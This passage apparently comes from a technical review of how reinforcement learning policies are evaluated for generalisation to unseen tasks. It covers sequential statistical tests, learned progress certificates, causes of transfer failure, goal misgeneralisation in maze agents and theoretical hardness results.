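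If the new policy is no better than the old one, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. A gambler who starts with 1 in such a game has at most a one in 20 chance of ever having 20 or more, however long the game lasts. The evaluator can therefore check the score after every pair and stop at any time, and the chance of a false finding stays at or below 5%.

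With ξ fixed at 0.5 and results of only 0 or 1, the score X rises by half when the new policy succeeds and the old one fails (a win), halves in the opposite case (a loss), and stays the same when the results match. Eight wins without a loss bring the score to 25.6, above the required 20. With one loss, it takes ten wins. If the true success rates are 0.9 for the new policy and 0.5 for the old, the score reaches 20 after about 20 pairs on average, but if they are 0.9 and 0.8, it takes about 170. N-SCORE improves on this by adjusting ξ to the results so far.

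The saving is therefore largest when one policy is clearly better. In the 2025 work, Snyder and colleagues compared two versions of a towel-folding policy, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 rollouts each. Their method, STEP, and two other sequential methods needed 17 to 23 rollouts per policy to find the difference. On a task of putting a carrot on a plate, the policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 rollouts, and no method reached a decision. That was the right outcome, because an eight-point gap in samples of that size could easily be chance.

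STEP requires a maximum number of trials in advance and spreads the permitted 5% risk of error evenly over them. N-SCORE is valid without a maximum, which makes it somewhat less sensitive in short tests. It also accepts any score between 0 and 1, which is an advantage for long tasks. When Snyder and colleagues scored simulated robot tasks by the share of subtasks completed, N-SCORE used 598 rollouts where a fixed test would have used 2,000. STEP, which only accepts success or failure, used 1,280. For a car that has to visit five goals in order, the share of goals reached would be a natural score.

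Comparing several methods also raises the risk of a false finding, because each pair of methods is a separate test. DIBS and its five rivals make 15 pairs. Splitting a 5% error rate equally among them leaves 0.33% per pair, so X would have to reach 300 instead of 20, which at ξ = 0.5 takes 15 straight wins instead of eight. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) lowers these targets by passing the error allowance of each decided pair to the pairs still undecided. With three policies and an equal split, each of the three pairs starts with a target of 60. Once one pair is decided, the target for the other two falls to 40, and once a second is decided, the target for the last falls to 20.

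AnyRank also uses simulations or earlier trials to give more of the allowance to the pairs that look easiest to separate. A wrong guess makes the test longer but doesn't raise the error rate, as long as the evaluator fixes the split before the test begins. In tests on robot data, AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than earlier methods with the same guarantee.

The same betting rule can test one policy against the 0.9 success threshold. With r₀ set to 0.9 and ξ to 0.5, each success multiplies the score by 1.05 and each failure by 0.55. A policy with a true success rate of 0.99 would pass after about 70 rollouts on average, and one with a rate of 0.95 after about 180. Passing would also be stronger evidence that the true rate exceeds 0.9 than in the GenRL and DIBS experiments, where a policy with a true rate of exactly 0.9 passes nearly half the time.

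When a test stops early, its conclusion is still reliable, but the average at that point is not. For example, if a test ends after eight straight wins, we can conclude that the new policy is better, but its true success rate is probably below the observed 100%.

The guarantee also depends on independent trials from one unchanging distribution, as Snyder and colleagues point out. Rollouts of a single task meet this condition, but successive tasks in an inductive family do not, because each is further from the training tasks than the last. None of these methods can therefore simply replace the five-failure cut-off. An evaluator could get round this by fixing a range, such as tasks 6 to 105, and drawing a task from it at random for each pair of rollouts. The test would compare the two methods' average success over that range, which the evaluator would have to choose before seeing any results.

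## Checking progress along a run

A count of solved tasks records only how each run ended, so a car that stopped just short of its goal counts the same as one that drove the wrong way from the start. In their June 2026 paper, Subramanian and colleagues propose inspecting the whole trajectory, the sequence of states that a run passes through. They train a function, called a certificate, to score each state so that the score falls steadily while an agent makes proper progress. They then run an agent on unseen tasks and count the states where the score breaks that pattern. The term comes from control theory, where engineers use such functions to prove that a controller reaches its target or stays out of danger.

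### Four conditions on a score

The certificate C(s, i) takes a state s and a task number i and returns a number. Subramanian and colleagues define it relative to a set of example runs. In the table, sⱼ is the state at step j of a run, and εᵢ is a positive number that may differ between tasks.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | C(s, i) ≥ 0 | The score is never negative at a safe state on an example run. |
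| Falling | C(sⱼ, i) > C(sⱼ₊₁, i) + εᵢ and C(sⱼ₊₁, i) ≥ 0 | Until the run reaches the goal, each step lowers the score by more than εᵢ without taking it below zero. |
| Handover | C(goal state of task i, i) > C(start state of task i + 1, i + 1) | Every run of the next task starts lower than any run of this task ended. |
| Unsafe | C(s, i) < 0 | The score is negative at every unsafe state, whether or not a run visits it. |

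The paper's formula for the handover condition compares the two tasks' goal states, which makes it weaker than the condition as worded. If task 0 ends at 5, task 1 could start at 7 and end at 4 and still satisfy the formula. The training procedure and the table both follow the wording.

Here are four invented runs, with εᵢ = 0.5 for both tasks.

| Run | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
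|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 0 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 5.0 (goal) | |
| Task 1, direct | 4.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 (goal) | |
| Task 1, detour | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 (goal) |
| Task 1, collision | 4.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 | −0.7 (obstacle) | |

The run of task 0 and the direct run of task 1 satisfy every condition. Each step lowers the score by at least 0.9, and task 1 starts at 4.4, below the 5.0 where task 0 ended. The detour run breaks the falling condition once, when the score rises from 3.1 to 3.4, although the car still reaches its goal. The collision run breaks it at the last step, where the score drops below zero.

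### The theorem and its reach

The paper proves that if a certificate exists for a set of example runs, every run in the set satisfies its reach-avoid task. Each run starts in a safe state, so its score starts at zero or above. Every step before the goal lowers the score by more than εᵢ, and the score can't go below zero, so the run must reach the goal within C(s₀, i)/εᵢ steps, rounded up. For task 0 in the example, this bound is 9.0/0.5 = 18 steps. The run also never enters an unsafe state, because unsafe states have negative scores.

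This proof does not use the handover condition, the only one that connects one task to the next. The theorem also covers only the example runs, which come from the training tasks. An unseen task has no example runs, so the safe, falling and handover conditions do not constrain it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a policy will solve task 12, or even that the certificate's scores are sensible there.

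In an earlier workshop version, *Certification-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Zikelic and Bansal also stated the converse, that a certificate exists whenever the runs succeed. That version had one example run per task, so a score could fall in equal steps from start to goal. The June paper allows several runs per task and drops the converse, which is false in that setting. Suppose one successful run passes through point p and then point q, while another passes through q and then p. The falling condition requires C(p, i) to be both above and below C(q, i), so no certificate exists for the two runs.

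Other researchers have guarantees for unobserved runs, but these rely on an assumption about where the runs come from. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) train a certificate on sampled runs of a single system and bound the probability that it fails on a new run whose starting state comes from the same distribution.

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, do something similar for unseen tasks, using only rollouts of the finished policy. In their introductory example, an agent crosses a short corridor and may slip at each step, and the probability of slipping varies between tasks. From 250 sampled tasks with 1,000 rollouts each, they computed a 99% confidence lower bound on the share of tasks where the policy reaches a required success rate. The bound was close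 to the true share.

Like N-SCORE's guarantee, this one would apply to a numbered family only if an evaluator drew the tasks at random from a fixed range. A small sample would also give a weak bound. If a policy solved all of 15 randomly drawn tasks, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence only that it solves at least about 82% of the tasks in the range.

### Learning the score from a planner's runs

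Subramanian and colleagues collect their example runs with a planner, a program that searches for a route using known dynamics. They sample many runs of each training task and label each run by whether it satisfies the task. They keep only collisions as failures and leave out runs that neither collide nor arrive, since a longer run might have succeeded.

The certificate is an LSTM with two layers of 32 units for the cars and the two-link arm and three layers of 64 for a larger arm. Its training sequences join one run from each training task, in task order. The loss that Subramanian and colleagues minimise has one term per condition:

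safe: λ_safe × max{0, −C(sⱼ, i)}, summed over safe states

falling: max{0, C(sⱼ₊₁, i) + εᵢ − C(sⱼ, i)}, summed over steps between safe states

handover: max{0, C(start of task i + 1, i + 1) + εᵢ − C(goal of task i, i)}, summed over pairs of runs

unsafe: λ_unsafe × max{0, C(sⱼ, i)}, summed over unsafe states

The weights λ_safe and λ_unsafe scale the safe and unsafe terms. Each term is zero when its condition holds and grows with the size of the violation. In the example above, the detour's rise from 3.1 to 3.4 gives a penalty of 3.4 + 0.5 − 3.1 = 0.8, and the direct run has no penalty.

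A low loss does not make the network a certificate in the strict sense. The definition covers every unsafe state, but the loss includes only those in the example collisions. The definition also assigns a single score to each pair of state and task number, but an LSTM's output depends on its earlier inputs, so the same state can get different scores depending on how the agent reached it.

The network must also extrapolate, like the policies it evaluates. In the car experiments, it trains on tasks 0 to 4 and then scores runs of tasks 5 to 19. GenRL's ablations showed that a network that takes the task number as input can do well on the training tasks but fail on every later one.

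The conditions make this harder, because the scores must keep falling from task to task without going below zero. In the example, task 1 ends at 1.1, so a three-step run of task 2 would have to start below 1.1 and fall by more than 0.5 three times, which would take it below zero. No agent could avoid a violation unless ε₂ were smaller. For families without obstacles, the network's last layer can't output a negative number, so its scores would level off at zero, and every further step before the goal would count as a violation.

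A direct check would be to run the planner on the unseen tasks and count its violations. If its successful runs had a high violation rate, the certificate would be at fault. Subramanian and colleagues report no such check.

### Counting violations

Subramanian and colleagues evaluate an agent by running it on each unseen task and calculating the percentage of states across all the runs that violate a condition. They conclude that agents with lower percentages generalise better. The detour in the example has one violation in five states, or 20%.

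After a collision, every later step counts as a violation. In a run of 30 steps, a car that hits an obstacle at step 4 has at least 26 violations, a rate of 87%. A car that hits it at step 28 may have only two or three, a rate of 7 to 10%. The second car also failed, but it scores better than the detour, which succeeded.

An agent can also have a low violation rate without ever colliding or reaching its goal. If a car drives in a circle on which the score falls for ten steps and jumps back up on the eleventh, its violation rate is about 9%, however long it circles. The proof requires the falling condition to hold at every step, so a run that satisfies it at 91% of steps has no guarantee.

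### Violation rates beside solved tasks

The experiments cover four simulated environments. Subramanian and colleagues repeated each one ten times.

| Environment | What the agent controls | Numbers in the state | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | a car with orientation and velocity | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Car2D | a car as a point on a plane | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Reacher | a two-link arm | 2 | 4 | 6 |
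| Fetch-Reach | a seven-joint arm | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The comparison covers ten methods, including GenRL, VariBAD, the state machines of Inala and colleagues, and plain PPO and ARS. Every unseen task tests how well they extrapolate. Within each family, the same certificate is used to score all ten methods, so their rates are comparable.

Subramanian and colleagues report that lower violation rates went with more solved tasks in all experiments. GenRL and VariBAD had consistently low rates in the families without obstacles, while ARS and PPO did poorly everywhere. In the families with obstacles, most methods had high rates and solved few tasks, and some runs had rates above 90%.

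They call the correlation strong but give no correlation coefficient. The June paper shows each method's rate only as a bar or marker in a chart, with the number of solved tasks beside it. The error bars are also ambiguous, since the text describes them as the variance across runs and one caption as the range from lowest to highest. Computing a rank correlation across the ten methods for each family would take little extra work.

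The workshop version gives some violation rates. On the car, one bar shows 92.93% with 0 of 15 tasks solved, and another shows 4.83% with all 15 solved. At these extremes, almost any sensible measure would agree with the count of solved tasks. A violation rate would be most useful for separating methods that solve, for example, five and eight tasks. The workshop text also gives 4.56% for GenRL on the car, 3.57% for VariBAD on Reacher and 26.81% for a method it does not name on Fetch-Reach. Those three rates include the training tasks, on which the certificate was fitted, so they may understate violations on unseen tasks.

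The workshop version also defines success inconsistently, first counting a task as solved if the run reaches the goal safely, then, in explaining the charts, counting it as passed if the run has few enough violations. The second definition is circular because the two measures would then agree automatically. The June paper removes the circularity by treating the number of solved tasks as a separate ground truth, but it doesn't give the share of rollouts that must succeed for a task to count as solved.

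### How independent the two measures are

Even with separate definitions, a collision affects both measures, because it makes the task a failure and the rest of the run is counted as violations. In families with obstacles, part of the correlation therefore comes from this counting rule and would appear even if the learned scores were useless. Counting violations only up to the collision would show how much the certificate adds. The obstacle-free families are better evidence because their violation rates depend only on the learned scores.

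The method also doesn't reduce the number of tests. Subramanian and colleagues object to ordinary evaluation partly because running agents on many new environments is resource-intensive. But their method runs each agent on the unseen tasks too, and they used the same 15 or six tasks for both measures. By the time the violations can be counted, the evaluator already knows whether the run reached its goal. To show that the method needs fewer tests, they would have to show that violation rates on two or three tasks predict how many of the 15 an agent solves.

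Another difficulty is that a good policy may not move like the planner. Subramanian and colleagues note in the DIBS paper that very different policies can accomplish the same task. If the planner always passes an obstacle on the left, the certificate has no training data on the right, and its scores there may rise or fall arbitrarily. An agent that passes safely on the right could then have many violations.

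The workshop experiments show signs of this effect. Subramanian and colleagues trained some certificates on the planner's runs and others on runs of the agent under evaluation. Agents typically had more violations under the planner's certificate. The researchers attribute the difference to departures from ideal behaviour, but it would also arise if an agent took a different route that worked equally well. A violation rate therefore measures resemblance to the example runs as well as progress. Training on example runs that cover different routes would help, provided the routes don't visit the same points in conflicting orders.

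The approach also needs good example runs and deterministic dynamics, meaning that each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that good examples may be hard to get in complex or poorly understood environments, and that the examples must represent the wider family. On a real robot, a gust of wind or a slipping wheel can raise the score for a step even if the policy chose the right action, and the count would include this as a policy error.

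### Finding where an agent goes wrong

According to Subramanian and colleagues, the main advantage of a certificate over a count of solved tasks is that it can identify the states and actions where an agent goes wrong. In the 2026 doctoral paper, Subramanian matches kinds of violation to kinds of failure. A score that stops falling within a task suggests poor progress, a break at the handover between tasks suggests poor transfer, and a negative score suggests unsafe behaviour. For GenRL, this could help show whether the policy-evolution rule drifts from one task to the next or the base policy was weak from the start.

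A violation may occur well after the mistake that caused it. As written, the falling term in the loss also applies to the example collisions, up to their last safe step, so the certificate is trained to make the score fall on the way into an obstacle as well as on the way to the goal. In the collision example, the score drops from 4.4 to 3.1 to 0.9 before the crash, which looks like faster progress than the direct run made. The only violation is at the wall, but the wrong turn may have come two steps earlier. Applying the falling term only to successful runs would remove this problem.

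An evaluator could test the claim by replacing the agent's action at each flagged state with the planner's and checking whether the run then succeeds. As a baseline, the evaluator could replace the same number of actions at randomly chosen states. Subramanian and colleagues report no such experiment, and Subramanian describes the certificate work so far as initial steps.

Subramanian also plans to use certificates during training and to treat violations as counterexamples for correcting the policy-evolution rule. An agent trained this way could learn to exploit errors in the learned score, for instance by circling where the score mostly falls. Its violation rate would then no longer be an independent test, and evaluators would have to return to counting solved tasks.

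## Where transfer to unseen tasks fails

A policy can fail on an unseen task because the learning method is weak, because the right behaviour changes abruptly within the task family, or because the training tasks don't determine the right behaviour. The clearest way to find the cause is to change one of these and hold the others fixed. When Subramanian and colleagues removed DIBS's neighbour penalty, the tasks stayed the same but the best run solved far fewer unseen ones, so the failure came from the method. Cobbe and colleagues kept the game the same but trained on more CoinRun levels. This nearly closed the performance gap between training levels and new ones, so the original agent had trained on too few. Most other failures lack such a clear comparison, and several have more than one cause.

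### Distance from the training tasks

GenRL and DIBS get the policy for task 20 by applying one learned rule 20 times, so any error in the rule's coefficients compounds. Suppose the right rule multiplies a weight by 1.05 for each task and the learned rule multiplies it by 1.06. By task 5 the weight has grown by a factor of 1.34 instead of 1.28, which makes it about 5% too large. By task 20 it has grown by a factor of 3.21 instead of 2.65, which makes it 21% too large.

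How fast the error grows depends on the coefficient's value. The table shows an error of 0.01 in κ₁ for a weight that starts at 1, with κ₀ = 0.

| Right κ₁ | Learned κ₁ | Error in the weight at task 5 | Error at task 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The three errors are nearly the same size at task 5, so it is hard to tell the rules apart from the rewards on tasks 0 to 5. By task 20, one error is 18 times as large as another. An error in κ₀ follows the same pattern. If κ₀ is 0.01 too high, the weight at task 20 is off by 0.09 when κ₁ is 0.9, by 0.20 when it is 1 and by 0.33 when it is 1.05. To keep a growing weight within 10% of its correct value, κ₁ has to be accurate to about 0.5% at task 20 and 0.1% at task 100.

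These errors then multiply across a network's layers. The network in the GenRL preprint has two hidden layers, so a signal passes through three sets of weights. If every weight is 21% too large and the biases are zero, the output signal is about 1.8 times (1.21³) as strong as it should be.

Errors in the weights don't always make the car fail a task, because it observes its position at every step and can correct its course. Nobody has measured how the error grows in these experiments. The evidence is indirect, mainly that GenRL's count for one family varied between 15 and 116 with the length of training. A simple way to measure the error directly would be to train a teacher on a few of the unseen tasks, only for comparison, and plot how far the rule's actions differ from the teacher's as the task number rises.

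This failure belongs mainly to the method. DIBS limits the drift only by always training on the last task of the family.

### More stages in each task

The number of unseen tasks GenRL solved, at the best of five training lengths, fell as subgoals were added. Part of the fall occurs because the stages' success rates multiply. Choosing the best length does not explain the rest, because the counts also fell with training fixed at 1,000 iterations. In Subramanian and colleagues' preprint, the counts at that length for one to five subgoals are 11, 11, 8, 6 and 5 without an obstacle and 8, 7, 6, 5 and 5 with one.

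Longer tasks also needed more training. Without an obstacle, the single-goal family had its highest count after 200 iterations, while the families with four and five subgoals reached theirs after 600.

Transfer may also fail where one stage passes control to the next. GenRL trains each stage from the states that the previous stage's rollouts reach, and those rollouts come only from training tasks. In an unseen task, the earlier stage's policy is also extrapolated, so it may leave the car somewhere the later policy has never started from. For a car whose state is only its position, the small tolerance around each subgoal keeps this mismatch small. The mismatch would matter more for a machine with momentum, which could reach the right waypoint at the wrong speed.

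As goals were added, VariBAD's performance fell faster than that of the methods built on a policy-evolution rule, and MAML's fell too. Both methods learned fewer of their training tasks as well, so much of their decline came from failing to learn those tasks. GenRL and DIBS get the current stage from the specification. Giving VariBAD the current stage as an input would show how much of the gap comes from having to remember which goals it has reached.

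### Obstacles

Most methods did badly on the obstacle families in the 2026 certificate experiments. Subramanian and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Car2D, whose state is just a pair of coordinates, to check whether the size of the state was the cause. Performance was about as poor, and they conclude that obstacles are hard even in simple settings.

One reason is that a collision ends the run. A car that steers 3 degrees off course drifts about half a unit sideways over ten units. On an open plane it can correct this at the next step, but beside a wall it crashes. The risk of collision also grows with the number of steps. A policy with a 1% chance of collision at each step gets through 15 steps 86% of the time and 60 steps 55% of the time, both below the 0.9 threshold.

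A fixed obstacle also makes the task family less regular. If the start and goal both move half a unit to the right with each task and the plane is empty, the path in task 7 is the path in task 0 shifted by 3.5 units. If a wall stays in place, the car's clearance differs in every task, and it may need a detour in some tasks but not in others. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the task family, and part may come from GenRL's reward, whose published formula has no term for obstacles.

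The obstacle lowers GenRL's best count less as tasks get longer. With one subgoal the best count fell from 13 to 8, but with five subgoals it stayed at 5. Something else was evidently already limiting performance on the longest tasks.

### When the right route flips

An obstacle can also make neighbouring tasks require opposite behaviour. Suppose a wall runs from x = −2 to x = 2, the goal lies behind it, and the car starts three units in front of the wall, half a unit further right in each successive task. To pass half a unit clear of the nearer corner, the car needs these headings, measured from straight ahead.

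| Task | Start (x) | Heading for the shorter route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.75 | 14° left |
| 1 | −1.25 | 23° left |
| 2 | −0.75 | 30° left |
| 3 | −0.25 | 37° left |
| 4 | 0.25 | 37° right |
| 5 | 0.75 | 30° right |

A rule that fits tasks 0 to 3 will send the car about 42° left in task 4. Fitting one rule to good teachers for both task 3 and task 4 is worse, because a compromise between 37° left and 37° right sends the car straight at the wall.

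Subramanian and colleagues tested a family like this in an appendix to the DIBS paper. They report that GenRL, which fits one rule, often collapsed to a single route, such as always going left. To get the switch, they changed the procedure in four steps:

1. Train a teacher for each training task without the neighbour penalty, so that each one finds its own best route.
2. Sort the teachers' runs into two groups by the path they take.
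3. Fit one policy-evolution rule to the tasks in the left group and another to those in the right group.
4. For each task, generate the policy from the rule for its group.

The two-rule version switched sides where it should and satisfied the specification more often than the single rule did. The result is reported only in words, without success rates, so the size of the gain is unknown.

The paper doesn't explain how to assign an unseen task to a group. If the training tasks are 0, 3, 6 and 9 and the switch happens between 3 and 6, it is unclear which group tasks 4 and 5 belong to. The choice may matter little, because both routes are almost equally long near the switch. The researchers also set the number of groups at two, which suits one obstacle, but a family of tasks with several walls would need a way to find the number.

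GenRL's guards can handle this kind of switch, but only when the specification lists the alternatives, as in the branching tasks with two named waypoints. The specification here requires only reaching the goal and avoiding the wall, so its graph has one edge and no alternatives to switch between. Someone who knew about the two routes could add them to the specification with "or", but sorting the teachers' runs finds them without that knowledge.

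In task 4, the always-left policy still satisfies the specification by a slightly longer route, since the left-hand corner is 4.1 units away and the right-hand one 3.8. By task 10, the start has moved past the end of the wall, so the direct route is clear, while the left-hand detour begins with a leg of 6.5 units. The single rule therefore fails when the detour exceeds the step limit or when the rule can no longer produce the sharp turn. The best policy switches sides abruptly, but going left can remain acceptable after the switch, so a method that looked for any sequence of working policies could postpone the failure. It would still need training tasks from beyond the switch to learn the right-hand route.

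### Learning the wrong goal

In the failures described so far, the agent pursues the right goal but doesn't reach it. An agent can also competently pursue a goal its designers never intended, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict which goal an agent will pursue.

Brown and Young trained agents with PPO to find an object in small mazes, giving a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. The object had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring), and it stayed the same through 3 million steps of training. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies on a second object, which gave 96 two-stage agents. Another 190 agents also trained with distractors, objects that earned nothing. To test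 the agents, they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to find, with 100 mazes per pair.

The agents' choices between objects were coherent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of an agent's pairs to give each object a score, like a chess rating. Among the remaining pairs that had a clear favourite, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 90% of cases. Training had not required consistent preferences between objects.

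Three features of the training history shaped these preferences:

- Shape generally mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross went for other crosses much more than for other red objects. The cross was the strongest feature and black, the colour of the maze walls, the weakest. The diamond was an exception, since an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.
- Earlier goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross kept strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds.
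- A shared feature blocked the learning of a new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, and valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of training therefore mattered when the two goals had a feature in common, and otherwise made little difference.

Brown and Young simulate training to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. The simulation replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers, w. An object with features φ has the value v = φ · Sw, where the matrix S sets how readily an agent learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. When there is only one object, the simulated agent reaches it with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Training raises the goal's value until it levels off at 1/τ = 1.43, where τ = 0.70 is a fitted constant.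 At that value, the simulated agent reaches a lone goal 81% of the time.

If the hidden numbers start at zero, training on goal g gives another object x the value

v(x) = (1/τ) × (x · SSᵀg) / (g · SSᵀg).

The published matrix yields the following values for objects that share one feature with the training goal.

| Training goal | Same shape, new colour | Same colour, new shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross: 0.90 | Red ring: 0.35 |
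| Red diamond | Blue diamond: 0.60 | Red ring: 0.68 |

The formula reproduces the reversal for the diamond. It predicts that an agent trained on the red cross, when placed in a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, reaches the blue cross in 50% of runs, the red ring in 29% and neither in 21%.

Brown and Young fitted the method to the single-stage agents and used it to predict the two-stage ones. Its prediction error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for treating every outcome as equally likely. The error was 0.264 for a version that considered only the last training stage and 0.202 for one that ignored the order of the stages. An agent's earlier training therefore matters a good deal, and the order of the stages accounts for a small part of that. Each agent comes from a single training run, and all use the same kind of network in the same kind of maze. Shape's strong influence probably comes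 from the network, since earlier work found that image-recognition networks of this type favour shape over colour.

If the goal in every training task is a red cross, an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to seek red things or crosses, and the network's biases determine which one it learns. More mazes with the same red cross would not remove this ambiguity, but adding a blue cross as a second goal, or a red ring that earns nothing, would. Recording where failed runs end would show whether the agent sought the wrong goal or sought the right one and failed to reach it.

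### How few training tasks hide part of the problem

The red cross is an example of a more general problem. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, showed that a limited set of training tasks can turn a problem where the agent sees everything into one where something important is hidden from it.

Suppose an agent trains on two tasks. In each, it stands before a red door and a blue door, and a sign displays the task number. The exit is behind the red door in task 1 and behind the blue door in task 2. If the agent opens the wrong door, it loses 1 point and stays where it was. After training, it opens the right door every time. It is then tested on a task whose sign displays the number 3, and the training tasks don't show which door is right.

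The training tasks fit two worlds equally well, one in which odd numbers mean red and one in which every number above 1 means blue. The sign is in plain view, and an agent that knew which world it was in could use it to find the exit. This agent doesn't know, so the exit's location is effectively hidden. If the two worlds are equally likely and a run lasts at most 60 steps, the possible policies perform as follows.

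| Policy at sign 3 | Cost if the exit is behind red | Cost if it is behind blue | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open red | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Pick a door at random at each step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open red, then blue if red was wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Standard reinforcement learning tends to produce the policy in the top row, because a fully observed problem always has an optimal policy that takes a fixed action in each state. The best policy needs to remember its first attempt, although neither training task required memory.

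Ghosh and colleagues state this as a partially observed decision process called the epistemic POMDP. Each run takes place in one world, drawn at random from those that fit the training data, with more probable worlds drawn more often. The agent observes the state of that world but not which world it is. They prove that a policy's average score in this process equals its expected score at test time, provided the prior probabilities over worlds are right. In that case, the best policy for this process is also the best policy for the unseen tasks.

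Training scores can favour the wrong strategy. In one example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map. With enough practice it reads the training zoos' maps perfectly, so map reading scores higher in all of them. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, peeking is the better strategy in new zoos. In general, the best policy may take actions that are worse than the alternatives in every world that fits the training data.

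An experiment with pictures of clothing shows the effect in a trained network. The agent guesses a picture's label until it is right and loses a point for each mistake. DQN, a standard method, learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so when it was wrong about a new picture it kept repeating the same answer. Two altered versions performed just as well in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels from most to least likely.

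The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is, so adding randomness to every action does not always work. Suppose the red door has an 80% chance of being right. The best policy without memory picks each door in proportion to the square root of its probability, so it picks red two-thirds of the time. It makes 0.8 mistakes on average, compared with 1.0 for a policy that picks red 80% of the time and 0.2 for one that remembers which doors it has tried.

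LEEP, a practical method, trains four policies on overlapping random subsets of the training levels and penalises each for disagreeing with a combination of all four. On Procgen with 200 training levels, it scored higher than PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 Maze training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, and LEEP avoided this decline.

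The reasoning behind the penalty is similar to that behind DIBS's neighbour penalty. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a single policy does well if the separate policies each do well and the single policy can imitate them closely. The guarantee is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and non-negative rewards, it gives no useful bound unless the average disagreement, measured as the square root of the KL divergence (a standard distance between probability distributions), is below about 0.007.

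By this analysis, methods that can learn from a mistake within a run, as VariBAD is built to do, should be better suited to inductive families. Within a stage, GenRL's and DIBS's policies respond only to the current state, so they can repeat an error indefinitely. But a second attempt helps only if the agent survives the first, and it doesn't survive hitting an obstacle. LEEP's way of representing uncertainty also suits interpolation better than extrapolation. Its four policies are trained on subsets of tasks 0 to 5, which never contain task 6, so they may agree on the wrong action there.

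### Similar tasks that are still hard to learn

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) proved in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that training on more tasks does not guarantee transfer to unseen ones, even when the tasks are similar in the usual sense.

They compare tasks with the same states and actions, H steps per run and a total reward of at most 1. Two tasks are close if, for every state and action, their rewards differ by at most ξᵣ and their transition probabilities by at most ξₜ. A classical result, the Simulation Lemma, then limits how much a policy's average total reward can differ between the tasks:

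difference ≤ H(ξᵣ + ξₜ).

If several tasks last 100 steps and have identical transitions, and their rewards differ by at most 0.0001 per step, a policy's total reward differs by at most 0.01 between tasks. An agent can therefore train on one task and use the same policy on the others. If the rewards differ by up to 0.01 per step, the bound rises to 1, which is the whole range of possible scores, so it no longer guarantees that the policy will transfer.

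Malik and colleagues show that this second level is difficult even under strong assumptions in the agent's favour. All tasks have the same deterministic transitions, and one policy is optimal from the starting state in every task. Any single task is easy to solve, and the agent can query a simulator at any state. Even so, for some families of tasks, finding a policy whose average score is within a quarter of a point of the best linear policy takes on the order of min(|A|ᴴ, 2ᵈ) queries, where |A| is the number of actions, H the number of steps, and d the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions and 50 steps, |A|ᴴ is about 10¹⁵.

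A simplified example, less demanding than their construction, is a tree of left and right turns, 50 turns deep. In each task, a different path gives a reward of 1/50 at every turn, so an agent can find it by following the small rewards. One further path gives no reward until its last turn, where it gives 1 in every task. An agent that follows the small rewards solves each training task perfectly but learns nothing about this shared path, which is the only one that works across the family. To find it, the agent has to search about 10¹⁵ possibilities.

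The same barrier holds if the rewards are identical and the transitions differ slightly. It also holds for agents that are allowed to adapt to a new task. In the worst case, if an agent can adapt with substantially fewer queries than it would need to solve the task from scratch, it must have made exponentially many queries in training.

Their positive result needs a stronger condition, that one policy is close to optimal from every state, not only from the start. With shared deterministic transitions and a way of estimating the best achievable score from any state, a simple algorithm then works. (They call it GenRL, but it is unrelated to the method of Subramanian and colleagues.) At each step it tries every action in n sampled tasks and keeps the one with the best average, where

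n = (H²/ε²) log(2H|A|/δ),

ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. For 20 steps, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n is about 295,000 tasks for each of the 20 steps. This is efficient by the standards of the theory, which only rules out exponential growth, and it is very far from five or six training tasks. Malik and colleagues themselves describe the setting as a toy one and the result as preliminary.

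Some of the car families meet this stronger condition and others do not. When only the start moves, a single policy can be good from every state in every task, and GenRL reached its highest count, 116, in this case. No single policy can do this when the goal moves, and the best count there was 21.

The hardness theorem concerns tasks drawn at random from a distribution and, in its main form, a single policy for all of them, so it doesn't show that generalisation is hopeless for families with moving goals. GenRL and DIBS use the task number to generate a new policy for each task. They also assume that a simple rule connects the policies, and the theorem doesn't rule out generalisation with this kind of extra structure. In terms of the two conditions that Rajabpour and colleagues set for programs and networks, the theorem describes an extreme case, in which a policy that generalises exists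 but is impractical to find.
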